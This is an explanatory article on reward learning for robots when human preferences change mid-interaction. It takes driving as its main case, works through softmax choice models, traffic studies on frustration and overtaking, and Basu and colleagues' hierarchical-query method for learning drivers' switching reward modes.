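# How robots learn human preferences that change during interaction, with driving as the main case

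## Reward functions, choices and what it means for a preference to change

Robots that drive, carry or assemble things alongside people need to estimate what those people want. Roboticists usually write this estimate as a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to behaviour the person prefers. The robot learns the rule from what the person does or from their answers to questions. Most of these methods use a static model, which assumes that each person has one reward function that never changes.

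A driver who normally leaves a generous gap to other cars may get stuck behind a slow vehicle, grow impatient, and overtake through a space they would have refused ten minutes earlier. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, describe such a driver as giving efficiency more weight than usual relative to collision avoidance. A robot that learned this driver's reward function on a quiet road will predict that they wait. A robot that learned from both situations will learn a compromise that may describe the driver badly in each.

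Whether the driver's preferences changed depends partly on what inputs the reward function takes.

### Scoring a trajectory

A trajectory, written ξ, is the full record of a stretch of behaviour: the state of the world at each moment (the positions and speeds of the cars, say) and what the driver did there. Nobody tries to score that record directly. A function φ first boils it down to a short list of numbers, the features. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses seven for driving, among them closeness to the centre of the lane, distance to other cars, speed and alignment with the road. Each feature has a weight, which fixes how much it counts and in which direction, and the reward is the weighted sum:

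R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

The form is old but still in use. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adopts it, adding up the features of every state along the trajectory. The form is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be any function of the trajectory that someone thinks to define.

Take a toy version with two features, speed and closeness to other traffic, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Waiting behind the slow vehicle scores 0.4 for speed and 0.1 for closeness. Overtaking scores 0.9 and 0.5. A calm driver puts a weight of 2 on speed and −5 on closeness, so:

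R(wait) = 2 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.3

R(overtake) = 2 × 0.9 − 5 × 0.5 = −0.7

This driver prefers to wait. People are not perfectly consistent, though, so the model also needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities. The usual one comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, and machine-learning researchers know it as the softmax. For two options it reads:

P(overtake) = exp(R(overtake)) / [exp(R(overtake)) + exp(R(wait))]

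With the numbers above, the calm driver overtakes with probability 0.50 / (0.50 + 1.35), or about 0.27. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, and the choice becomes nearly certain as the difference grows. Many versions multiply the rewards by a "rationality coefficient", which is large for people who choose consistently and near zero for people who choose almost at random.

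### Learning the weights from people

The robot observes only behaviour and has to infer w from it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates by driving or by steering the robot by hand, and the robot looks for weights under which that behaviour would have been likely. The same choice rule applies, except that the denominator now has to cover every trajectory the person could have produced, and a car has far too many to enumerate. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore uses a generated set of candidate trajectories. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) does much the same for small vehicles that travel in pairs. A planner proposes a finite set of motions, the candidate nearest to what the driver did counts as the driver's choice, and the fitting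 procedure adjusts one fixed set of weights to make those choices as probable as possible. Demonstrations provide a lot of information because they contain an action at every time step, but they are not always good evidence of what people want. Robot arms with many joints are hard to steer, and Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, cites earlier work suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

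Comparison queries avoid the steering problem. The robot shows the person two trajectories, often as short clips, and asks which they prefer. It starts with a spread of belief over possible weights and updates it after each answer using Bayes' rule. It multiplies its belief in each candidate set of weights by the probability of that answer if the candidate were true, then rescales so that the beliefs add up to one. Suppose the robot is considering only two candidates, the calm weights (2, −5) and a hurried set (6, −5), at even odds, and the person says they would rather wait. That answer has a probability of 0.73 under the calm weights and 0.27 under the hurried ones, so belief in the calm weights rises from 50% to 73%. One limit, noted by Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, is that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number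 leaves every preference in the same order, so which option a person strictly prefers depends only on the direction of w. Another is that a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. For this reason, Bıyık combines the two methods, using demonstrations to form a rough first belief and queries to refine it.

The arithmetic so far treats every answer as evidence about the same w. Suppose the person sits behind a tractor for a while and then answers the same question the other way. The robot's belief returns to 50%, and it is still 50% after a hundred such pairs of answers. Letting the robot choose from the whole range of weights doesn't help. It will fit something like (4, −5), which predicts a 50% chance of either answer in both conditions, when the true chance of a given answer is 27% in one and 73% in the other. Basu and colleagues make this point about drivers with two sets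 of priorities. A learner looking for a single reward function treats the change as noise, so it cannot tell an erratic person from a consistent one whose priorities changed.

Researchers who use static models generally know they are assuming that preferences stay fixed. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) explicitly excludes drivers who change their reward functions partway through a demonstration. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) infers a simulated passenger's weights from emotion scores and holds the preference constant throughout each experiment, noting that a preference that varied over time would need a dynamic model or some discounting of old comparisons. Assuming a constant preference seems reasonable for a short trip on an empty road, but much less so in traffic, where other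 drivers keep provoking the person whose weights the robot is trying to learn.

### Four explanations for one overtake

Suppose, then, that a driver waited at first and overtook later. At least four different stories fit.

One possibility is that the weights changed. For example, w has moved from (2, −5) to (6, −5), so speed now counts for more, and everything else is the same. Basu and colleagues take this view. They give each driver two modes with separate weights and learn what moves the driver between them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a working definition that suits this view. A person's reward function at a given moment is whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would output if run on them then, so it has changed if two runs at different times give different outputs. The definition is deliberately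 shallow. It counts hunger, mood and false beliefs as part of the reward function unless the method can separate them out. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person's reward function has changed when they stop wanting breakfast after eating it.

A driver's choices can also change while the weights stay the same, because the model left out a condition such as the time already lost. Perhaps the driver always valued speed more when late, and the robot had no feature for lateness. In a household example from *Context Matters* (2025), a stove that a person used to ignore becomes hot, and the robot should now keep away from it. The person preferred safety over efficiency all along, and the heat only made distance from the stove important. The paper's method learns the stable preference separately from the effect of context on each feature's importance, and twelve people in a study managed to teach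 it their own contextual preferences. For driving, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) supplemented the usual hand-written features with one that a neural network learned from people's comparison answers, and the model predicted those people's preferences better. So hand-written lists do miss things that matter to drivers, though the experiment did not test whether lost time is one of them.

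The driver may also simply have learned something. When the bend straightens out, they can see that the oncoming lane is empty. They trade speed against danger as before, but overtaking now looks less dangerous. Decision theorists have traditionally favored this explanation, to the point that Dietrich and List (2011) object that standard models of rational choice do not allow for genuine preference change at all. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* describes models of varying strictness. The strictest explains every change of preference by new information, a looser one also allows prior beliefs to shift, and the loosest allows fundamental desires to change too.

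Finally, the driver may want the same thing but have changed strategy. Basu and colleagues describe a car that merges aggressively in front of a driver, who slows down to let it in. In a similar situation later, the driver prevents the merge. They model this as a switch from a cooperative reward function to a competitive one, and suggest that such a driver thinks a shorter headway would have kept the other car out. But a driver who had wanted to keep their place from the start would just as naturally think this after discovering that leaving a gap does not work, and in that case w has not changed.

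### Rewriting a changing reward as a fixed one

Choices alone often cannot separate changed weights from an omitted condition. Imagine two drivers, Ana and Ben. Ana's weights change: speed is worth 2 to her when she sets out, and 6 once she has lost four minutes behind a tractor. Ben has one reward function for life, but it includes an extra feature, speed multiplied by minutes lost, with a weight of 1:

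R = 2 × speed + 1 × (minutes lost × speed) − 5 × closeness

Speed is worth 2 to Ben when he has lost no time, and 2 + 4 = 6 when he has lost four minutes. Ana and Ben therefore assign the same reward to every trajectory at both moments, and the choice rule gives both a 27% chance of overtaking at first and 73% later. No amount of data from those two moments would distinguish Ana from Ben.

Planning researchers have long handled rewards that depend on the past by adding memory to the state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded only the first time it achieves a goal. If the state includes one bit recording whether the goal has already been achieved, the reward no longer depends on history. For a driver, the added memory could record the mode they are in. A single reward function that takes the mode as an input stays fixed,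 by construction, when the mode changes.

Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen how to score a whole history, including how the person changes along the way, the machine's problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward and the same best policies. Their construction puts the entire history into the state, gives no reward until the last step, and then gives the whole score at once.

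Economists reached the same conclusion in a different way. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) discussed the old observation that the more good music a person hears, the stronger their taste for it becomes. They explained it by assuming that the taste stays constant while listening builds up "consumption capital", a skill that makes later hours of listening more productive. They said their thesis could not be proved directly, and that the choice between constant and changing tastes should rest on which view yields more useful results, which is a sensible way to choose in robotics too.

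### Where the descriptions come apart

After eight minutes in traffic, speed is worth 10 to Ben, and his chance of overtaking is 95%. Ana is in the same hurried state as before, so her chance is still 73%. If they then make up all the lost time on a fast stretch of road, Ben returns to 27% at once, while Ana may still be in the hurried state. A robot that had seen them only at zero and four minutes would have no reason to expect either difference.

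The difference can also be lost in averages. At two minutes, Ben has a 50% chance of overtaking. A group of drivers like Ana, half of whom have already switched, would also overtake 50% of the time, though none of them is undecided. Asking the same person several times would help, because drivers who had switched would still usually choose to overtake.

The rewriting guarantees that some extra variable will account for the past, but it doesn't identify that variable. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. A learning system that doesn't take this dependence on the past into account will behave sub-optimally. A robot can easily log lost minutes, but it may have to infer a person's mood from the same choices it is trying to predict.

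Changes in driving that come from new information or a new strategy can be recognised by when they reverse. A driver who overtook because they could see the road was clear should wait again at the next blind bend, however late they are. A driver who closed the gap to keep others out has no reason to do so when nobody is trying to merge.

The rewriting also leaves open which of a person's judgements counts. Carroll and colleagues observe that if the person's current state becomes just another input to the reward, the natural reading is to score each moment by what the person wants at that moment. But people also have views about times when they will be in a different frame of mind. For Ben this causes no conflict, because even when he is calm at home he agrees that speed should count for more when he is late. Ana, however, may be appalled at home by the overtake she wants when she is behind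 the tractor, and a car that drives her has to give one of those judgements priority.

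## Drivers held up behind a slower vehicle

Ana and Ben are invented, and real drivers may not become less careful the longer they are stuck behind a slow vehicle. Kinnear, Helman and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental and stated preference study of the factors that influence driver frustration*, call the evidence that frustration leads to dangerous overtaking "sparse", although many people believe it does. Older traffic models mostly inferred frustration from speeds and traffic flows rather than from drivers' own reports. A literature review commissioned by Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, identified only one study that directly examined frustration and overtaking. In that study, Kaub (1990) found that drivers on an American road attempted riskier overtakes as traffic got heavier.

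An Australian study in the same review gives some evidence against the idea that drivers grow more frustrated the longer they are stuck behind a tractor. Gunatillake and colleagues (2000) showed people films of city traffic and asked how frustrated they felt. Slow travel raised frustration markedly, but frustration rose little over time, and an index built from the ratings predicted hardly more than travel speed alone. These results may not apply to a driver behind a tractor on a country road, since the films showed city traffic.

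### What Scottish drivers said

The A9 between Perth and Inverness runs for 110 miles, and in 2017 only 30 of them were dual carriageway. On most of the rest, overtaking means driving into the oncoming lane. According to SPICe Spotlight's *The A9 dualling project* (2020), widening the road would return 89 pence for every pound spent, even with wider economic benefits included. This gave the Scottish Government a practical reason to study driver frustration there, and it commissioned consultants to put a monetary value on removing that frustration as well.

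In *An experimental study of factors associated with driver frustration and overtaking intentions* (2015), Kinnear, Helman, Wallbank and Grayson showed 183 people from the Perth and Inverness areas simulated clips from a driver's viewpoint. The clips covered every combination of the length of the platoon (the queue of vehicles ahead), its share of heavy goods vehicles, its speed and the opportunities to overtake. Four separate clips dealt with time already spent behind the platoon. Some participants had to imagine being under time pressure. After each clip, participants rated on paper how frustrated they would feel and how likely they would have been to try to overtake.

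Slower speeds and longer platoons generally made people more frustrated, though the size of the effect depended on the other variables. Greater frustration did not always come with a stronger intention to overtake, perhaps because a long platoon is both more annoying and harder to pass. The researchers also sorted participants by attitude into low, medium and high risk groups. The frustration of higher-risk drivers depended more on the situation, so a robot that learned one average rate of impatience would be wrong about most drivers.

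These are stated intentions from people who were in no danger and no hurry. Speed and platoon length describe the current traffic ahead of the driver, so a static model could include both as features and reproduce their effects without any change in the driver's preference weights.

The companion work measured how much people would give up to avoid frustration. In a stated-preference exercise, people chose between hypothetical routes, and researchers inferred from the trade-offs what they valued. The result is a multiplier on the value of time. With a multiplier of 1.2, a driver would count ten frustrating minutes as twelve ordinary ones. Transport Scotland's *Section 9 Economy* (2018), its guidance on appraising road schemes, lists three conditions that raise the multiplier significantly: oncoming traffic, travel below the desired speed, and heavy goods vehicles in the line of traffic ahead.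 None of them depends on how long the driver has already been stuck, so the twentieth minute counts the same as the first if the traffic hasn't changed. The guidance also warns that multipliers mostly do not transfer between routes, so a driver's weights learned on one road may not hold on another.

Changes to the A9 in October 2014 allow a rough comparison of modelled frustration with what drivers did. The speed limit for lorries over 7.5 tonnes rose from 40 to 50 mph on single-carriageway stretches, and average speed cameras started work at the same time. In *A9 HGV 50mph Speed Limit Pilot*, Paton, Zimare and Ruszkowski (2018) applied the multipliers to traffic counts from before and after the changes. Modelled frustration rose at all nine sites, from a range of 1.10–1.19 in 2013 to 1.16–1.28 in 2015. At Ralia it rose from 1.11 to 1.16, while on the single-carriageway Ralia Straight the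 proportion of traffic overtaking fell from 20% to 11% northbound and from 16% to 8% southbound.

Frustration, as measured by the multipliers, rose while overtaking roughly halved, so a robot that used such a score to predict overtaking on the A9 would have wrongly predicted an increase. The evidence for this is weak, because each overtaking survey covered a single day and the cameras may have deterred drivers from overtaking. Drivers also had less to gain from passing, since the average speed difference between cars and heavy lorries on these stretches fell from 6.7 mph in 2013 to 2.7 mph in 2017. Part of the modelled rise in frustration comes from a penalty for the cameras themselves, and in a separate small survey fewer drivers said that a lack of overtaking chances frustrated them.

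### A required gap that shrinks

Traffic engineers often skip the feelings and model impatience as a change in what a driver will accept. Abhishek, Mandjes and colleagues (2018), in *Congestion analysis of unsignalized intersections*, consider a junction without traffic lights, where drivers on a minor road wait for a long enough gap between cars on the main road. In the version with impatience, the gap a driver requires gets shorter after each failed attempt:

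T(k+1) = α(T(k) − Δ) + Δ

T(k) is the shortest gap, in seconds, that the driver will accept on attempt k. Δ is the floor it approaches, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it gets there. With α = 0.9 and Δ = 4, a driver who first wants 7 seconds will accept 0.9 × (7 − 4) + 4 = 6.7 seconds after one failure, then 6.43, then 6.19. Each failure removes a tenth of whatever remains above 4 seconds, so after ten failures the driver will accept 5.05 seconds. If cars pass at random, one every six seconds on average, the chance that the next gap is long enough rises from 31% to 43%.

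A driver who dislikes every second of waiting equally and knows how heavy the traffic is should still hold out for a 7-second gap after ten refusals. The traffic is the same, they dislike each further second as much as before, and no gap will recover the time already lost. If a driver starts to accept shorter gaps, that would therefore rule out the simplest fixed dislike of delay. It would not rule out Ben, for whom speed matters more with each minute lost, or a driver who is learning that long gaps are rarer on this road than they thought.

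Abhishek and colleagues cite Canadian fieldwork as evidence that drivers get impatient, but they assume the form this impatience takes and choose α and Δ to illustrate its effect on queues, so their formula is not evidence that gaps shrink. Crossing a main road also differs from overtaking, where the driver is already moving and has to get past another vehicle before the gap closes.

Their model counts failed attempts, not time spent waiting. With α = 0.8 and Δ = 1, once traffic on the main road passes a certain level, any further increase lets more cars leave the minor road. The gaps get shorter, but each refusal reduces the gap a driver will accept by enough to more than make up for it. A robot trying to predict impatience would need to know whether it depends on the number of refusals or on waiting time.

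### A patience threshold

Gong, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Energy Efficiency in a Mixed Traffic with Automated Vehicles*, instead add up the speed that a driver has lost. Their concern was an automated car that drives slowly to save fuel and so provokes people into overtaking it. In their model a driver decides to pass when

Σ(V_des − V_h) > α_pa

V_des is the speed the driver wants, V_h is their actual speed, and the sum runs over every sample since they began following the slow vehicle. The threshold α_pa represents the driver's patience. Since speed lost multiplied by time is distance, the threshold corresponds to how far the driver tolerates falling behind where they would otherwise have been.

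In one simulation, Gong and colleagues set the threshold at 500. With speeds in metres per second and ten samples per second, the rate in their driving data, that equals 50 metres of lost distance. A driver who wants to do 19 m/s behind an automated car doing 14 loses 5 metres every second and runs out of patience after 10 seconds. Behind a car doing 18, the driver would last 50 seconds, but the simulated road is 600 metres long, so they would reach the next junction in 33 seconds. This matches the simulation, in which the human driver overtook the automated car when it cruised at about 14 m/s and followed it all the way when it cruised at about 18.

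This driver stays just as careful after losing patience. A separate rule weighs the driver's gain from changing lanes against the disadvantage to the car behind in the new lane, and that rule stays the same however long the driver has waited. Waiting only makes the driver want to get past, whereas in the shrinking-gap model it makes people accept more danger. A robot that confused these two effects would either predict a reckless move from someone who is only looking for a safe opening, or fail to predict a reckless move that is coming.

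The threshold is also fixed. The behaviour switches suddenly, as Ana's does, but one unchanging rule and a running total are enough to produce the switch.

Gong and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 85,000 overtaking events from cars in everyday use around Ann Arbor, Michigan. This is far more behaviour than any of the experiments recorded, and the drivers were actually held up rather than asked to imagine it. But every event ended in an overtake, so the data leave out drivers who patiently stayed behind the slower vehicle. A driver who wanted to pass at once but had no opening for a minute would also appear very patient. Gong and colleagues took each driver's desired speed to be the highest speed in the five seconds after the lane change. Drivers speed up to pass, so this probably overstates the speed they wanted while following, and therefore how much speed they had lost.

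### Deciding in front of an oncoming car

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) examines the last few seconds before an overtake. Thirty people aged 18 to 35 each drove 130 trials in a simulator on a straight two-lane rural road. The car ahead slowed from 60 to 45 km/h to make them want to pass. When they pulled out to look, an oncoming car appeared, usually 240 or 280 metres away and 6 or 10 seconds from reaching them. They then either went ahead with the overtake or dropped back.

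In one session, participants believed that the oncoming car was automated. In the other, the experimenter sat at a second, unconnected simulator and pretended to drive the car. The same program controlled it in both sessions. Across 3,438 manoeuvres, Mohammad and colleagues found no evidence that people overtook more or less often when they believed the car was automated (p = 0.29), although individuals differed a good deal. People also did not overtake more often when the oncoming car braked briefly, as if to invite the overtake. They may not have noticed the braking from so far away, or on a simulator screen.

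Some earlier experiments at junctions found that people accept shorter gaps in front of automated cars, but the researchers had told participants beforehand how such cars behave. Studies that gave participants no such information found no difference. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that people's expectations of automated cars may explain the pattern. A driver who expects the other car to brake can accept a shorter gap without valuing safety any less.

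To describe the decision, they fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "overtake" at +1.4 and "stay" at −1.4. The evidence moves at an average rate of

s = α(TTA + β × distance − θ)

where TTA is the time in seconds until the oncoming car arrives and θ is the critical size of the gap. The fitted values were α = 0.05, β = 0.52 and θ = 148. When the car is 240 metres and 6 seconds away, the bracket comes to 6 + 124.8 − 148 = −17.2, and the evidence heads towards "stay" at 0.86 per second. At 280 metres and 10 seconds it heads towards "overtake" at 0.38 per second. Both rates fall as the car gets closer.

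The best of the four versions they tried also has a starting point that depends on the driver's own speed. Someone who is going faster when they pull out begins nearer to "overtake". This does not necessarily reflect a change in priorities, because participants controlled their own speed and some may have been going faster because they had already decided to overtake. Versions in which the boundaries close in as the oncoming car approaches, so that people decide on less evidence, fitted the response times worse. Mohammad and colleagues read this as a sign that urgency played little part, but the result only covers urgency over a couple of seconds. The experiment did not vary how long people had been following, so it cannot show whether ten minutes behind a tractor would have affected their decisions.

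### Changed drivers or different drivers

Comparing drivers who have waited for different lengths of time can also mislead, because those still waiting are not a random sample. Abhishek and colleagues include a case in which nobody is impatient: nine in ten drivers always need a gap of 6.22 seconds and the rest always need 14. If a car passes every six seconds on average, as before, the less cautious drivers leave sooner. Among the drivers still waiting after refusing five gaps, the share of cautious ones has grown from 10% to 37%, and the average required gap has risen from 7 seconds to 9.1. Anyone who pooled these drivers would conclude that waiting makes people more careful. If drivers also accepted shorter gaps as they became impatient, the two effects could cancel out.

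Looking only at overtakes can give too much weight to a few drivers who overtake often. In Griffith University's *Overtaking Heavy Vehicles Preliminary Results*, 32 people drove 165 simulated scenarios and did not overtake in 101 of them. One participant overtook 19 times in about ten minutes.

The Griffith drivers overtook trucks more when there were fewer safe opportunities, which resembles what Kaub found in heavier traffic. Both results could reflect growing impatience, but a fixed dislike of delay would also explain them. Where long gaps are rare, waiting for one takes longer, so a driver who dislikes delay will accept a shorter gap from the start. Better evidence of growing impatience would be drivers accepting shorter gaps over time while the traffic stays the same.

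A risky overtake can also depend more on the vehicle ahead than on the driver's mood. In *Overtaking automated truck platoons*, a simulator study of 38 drivers, Lin, Chen and Öztürk (2025) compared lines of automated trucks travelling at 80 and at 100 km/h. The faster trucks would have delayed drivers less, but more drivers either failed to overtake them or did so riskily, presumably because passing them takes longer. If frustration with slow travel were the main cause of risk, the result should have been the opposite.

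Surveys that Paton and colleagues cite offer one hint that a delay still affects drivers after it ends. In these surveys, 85% of respondents gave making up time lost behind a slow vehicle as a reason for speeding on the A9, and 61% did after the 2014 changes. These are self-reports, and Ben, who has one reward function for life, would also try to catch up. Still, the answers suggest that a model that considers only the road ahead is missing something.

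A cleaner test would give the same driver the same gap, in traffic they already know, after two minutes of following and again after ten. The study using the Scottish clips came closest, but it recorded only drivers' intentions. Mohammad and colleagues have most of what such a test needs, including a model that could help show which part of the decision changed. A lower θ after the long wait would mean that drivers were accepting gaps they used to judge too small, while a shifted starting point would mean that they were leaning towards overtaking before they looked at the gap. Repeating the trial after a few minutes on an open road, once the driver had made up the lost time, would help distinguish Ana's case from Ben's.

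## Reward dynamics: learning when a driver's priorities switch

Another way to find out whether a driver's priorities change is to ask the driver. In 2019 Basu and colleagues showed people clips of simulated traffic and asked which of two things their own car should do next. They used the answers to try to learn a person's reward dynamics, their term for what the person wants in each mode and what kind of experience moves them from one mode to another. The method worked on simulated drivers designed to have two modes. For each of ten real people, it learned two reward functions that were nearly the same.

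Berndt, Emmert and Dietmayer (2008) used a hidden Markov model to recognise which manoeuvre from a fixed list a driver was about to make. In such a model, an unseen state changes from step to step and affects what an observer records. Basu and colleagues later gave each hidden state a reward function instead, so that a robot could use the model to plan as well as predict.

### Two sets of weights and a rule for switching

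Each mode m has its own weight vector w_m, and a driver in that mode gives a trajectory ξ the reward

R_m(ξ) = w_m·φ(ξ)

The driver stays in one mode for the length of a clip and chooses between options by the softmax rule, using that mode's weights.

Take two features, speed and clearance, where clearance is the room around the car, so more of it is better. A calm driver gives them weights of (1, 3) and a hurried driver (3, 1). Overtaking has the features (0.9, 0.3) and staying behind has (0.3, 0.9). The rewards are:

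Calm: R(overtake) = 1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.8 and R(stay) = 1 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.0

Hurried: R(overtake) = 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 = 3.0 and R(stay) = 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.8

The difference of 1.2 gives the calm driver a 23% chance of overtaking and the hurried driver a 77% chance.

Switching needs a second set of weights. A mode-utility function scores the clip that the driver has just experienced, once for each mode:

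U_m(ξ) = β_m·φ(ξ)

The higher a mode scores, the more likely the driver is to be in it next. If the driver was in mode m during the clip, the probability of mode m′ afterwards is

P(m → m′) ∝ G(m, m′) × exp(U_m′(ξ))

where ∝ means that the robot rescales the results to add up to one. G is a matrix that says how readily people move between modes whatever they have just experienced, and the designer fills it in beforehand. If it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the driver never changes mode. Equal entries everywhere favour no switch over any other. With three modes, a designer might allow a defensive driver to become neutral but not to jump straight to offensive. The driver's mode at the very start is also unknown, so the robot takes its probabilities from the long-run shares of time that G implies.

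With two modes and equal entries, G cancels out and only the difference between the two β vectors matters. Suppose that difference, hurried minus calm, is −3.47 for speed and +3.47 for clearance. A crawl with speed 0.1 and clearance 0.5 then gives 3.47 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.39, which makes the odds of being hurried exp(1.39), or 4 to 1. Free flow with speed 0.9 and the same clearance reverses the odds. So the driver is hurried with probability 80% after a crawl and 20% after free flow, and the chance of overtaking is:

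After a crawl: 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.23 = 66%

After free flow: 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.23 = 34%

Basu and colleagues' motivating example is a driver who lets another car merge and then regrets it. But their formula doesn't calculate what the driver would have gained in the other mode. The β weights are free parameters, separate from w, that the robot fits to the answers. They could equally describe someone who becomes more careful after driving very slowly.

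### What a static model makes of this driver

A static model learns a compromise here, as it did with the driver behind the tractor. If half the questions come after slow traffic and half after free-flowing traffic, the driver overtakes in 50% of the cases, and the robot infers equal weights on speed and clearance. It then predicts a 50% chance of overtaking every time, which is always 16 percentage points too high or too low.

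The result also depends on which questions the robot asked. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the standard way of fitting one reward function to pairwise answers finds the function whose predictions are closest, on average, to the true answer probabilities, with each pair of options weighted by how often it appears in the data. If three quarters of the questions had come after a crawl, the same driver would have appeared to overtake 58% of the time. Two robots could therefore learn different "fixed" preferences from the same person if they had driven that person through different traffic.

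### Linked questions

In an ordinary comparison query, the clips are short and unrelated to those in earlier queries, so the robot cannot link a changed answer to the experience that caused it.

Basu and colleagues therefore use hierarchical queries, which have three parts. The person first watches a context clip without answering a question. They then choose between two continuations of that clip, and finally between two continuations of the option they chose. The context clip is meant to reset the person's mode, on the assumption that the mode depends only on what they have just experienced.

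The robot never sees the modes, so it adds up every combination that could have produced the two answers a₁ and a₂:

P(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(m₁ | context clip) × P(a₁ | m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁, chosen clip) × P(a₂ | m₂)

The sum runs over all values of m₁ and m₂, the modes during the two comparisons. (When G has unequal entries, the sum also has to cover the mode during the context clip.)

Suppose the driver from the example watches a crawl, chooses to stay behind, and then chooses to overtake when the same two options come up again. Staying behind has speed 0.3 and clearance 0.9, so it raises the odds of being hurried to 8 to 1. The case where the driver was hurried throughout contributes 0.127 to the probability of these two choices, and the case where the driver was calm at first and became hurried while waiting contributes 0.105. The two cases that end in a calm mode together add less than 0.01, which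 brings the total to 0.24.

| Answers | After a crawl | After free flow | Static model, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake, then stay | 47% | 24% | 25% |
| Overtake, then overtake | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Stay, then overtake | 24% | 47% | 25% |
| Stay, then stay | 10% | 19% | 25% |

This driver normally changes their answer. The robot starts with a uniform belief over all allowed values of w and β and updates it by Bayes' rule after each pair of answers.

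Basu and colleagues keep this manageable with two restrictions. They limit the length of the weight vectors, although the numbers above do not include this limit. They also impose an order on the modes. Without an order, swapping the labels "calm" and "hurried" throughout would change no probability, and a robot that averaged over both labellings would learn nothing about either mode.

### Choosing which question to ask

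Since each answer carries little information, Basu and colleagues have the robot choose its questions using a criterion called volume removal. After an answer, the robot multiplies its belief in each candidate by the probability of that answer under that candidate. This shrinks the total of its beliefs, which the robot then rescales. If an answer had a probability of 25% under every candidate, the total would shrink by 75% before rescaling. The robot chooses the question with the largest expected shrinkage, averaged over the answers it thinks the person might give.

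The method draws a sample of candidate reward dynamics from its current belief. For each query in a database, it calculates how likely each of the four possible pairs of answers is across the sample. It then picks the query whose four probabilities are closest to equal, because those answers are the hardest to predict from its current belief.

Bıyık later proved that a query comparing two identical options achieves the highest possible score under this criterion, because each answer has a probability of 50% under every candidate. The robot learns nothing from the answer, since belief in every candidate falls equally and rescaling restores the original values. A database of random queries is unlikely to contain a pair of identical options, but the criterion still favours options that the person can hardly tell apart.

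Comparisons between options that a person finds about equally good seem especially unhelpful for learning about modes. The person will answer more or less at random, and a learner that allows for hidden modes may wrongly infer that their priorities have changed.

Bıyık recommends choosing the query with the highest information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty most. For such a query, each candidate model of the driver's preferences predicts one answer with confidence, but different models predict different answers. These queries are also easier for people to answer.

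### Simulated drivers

The simulations used five driving features: closeness to the edges of the road, speed, position relative to the lane centre, distance to other cars and alignment with the road. The database held 10,000 randomly generated hierarchical queries. Basu and colleagues measured learning by the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They calculated this cosine separately for each mode's reward weights and for the difference between the two sets of mode-utility weights.

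The first experiments used unconstrained random features, which did not have to be achievable by a real car, and simulated users who always chose the more probable option and moved to the more probable mode. For five such users, the learned weights converged well to the true ones. With driving clips and the same kind of user, choosing queries by volume removal instead of at random sped up learning for one of the two modes.

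Noisy users, who chose and switched according to the probabilities, were harder to learn from. The method still recovered both reward functions, but it needed more queries to learn the transition weights. This is a problem for a robot that has to predict when someone will become impatient, because it would rely on those weights. The robot also learned a mode's weights more slowly when the user was in that mode less often. If a driver is hurried on one trip in ten, the robot would therefore need many queries to learn what they want on those trips.

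All of these simulated users followed the same model that the robot was fitting. The simulations therefore show that the method can find two modes in a driver who has them, given enough answers, but they cannot show that people have such modes.

### Ten people

Basu and colleagues recruited ten participants. The researchers first learned a general set of reward dynamics from 50 hierarchical queries and used it as the starting point for each participant, mainly so that learning began from something like legal driving.

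Participants then watched a context clip followed by five continuations, and rated each continuation on a seven-point scale for how far they agreed with the statement "I would like to ride this car". Two continuations were the best available trajectories under the participant's two learned reward functions. Two came from versions of those functions with random noise added to the weights, and the fifth came from a much more heavily randomised version.

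Participants rated the two learned reward functions highest, by a statistically significant margin, and the randomised one lowest. Everyone wanted speed and disliked being close to other cars, but preferences for lane position and alignment varied more. Basu and colleagues conclude that the method learns weights that represent people's driving preferences.

This is some evidence that the weights are good, but not that two sets are better than one, because the study had no static model for comparison. A single well-fitted reward function would probably also have beaten noisy copies of itself.

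The two learned reward functions were very similar. Basu and colleagues applied each person's two functions to the average features of the trajectories in the database, and the resulting rewards differed by 6% to 12%. Participants sometimes preferred the trajectory from one function and sometimes the other, but their ratings did not depend significantly on the mode that the context clip was meant to put them in. The paper's abstract describes reward dynamics as matching human preferences accurately, but Bıyık's thesis, which reports the same study, calls the results "inconclusive" on whether people change their preferences in response to other drivers.

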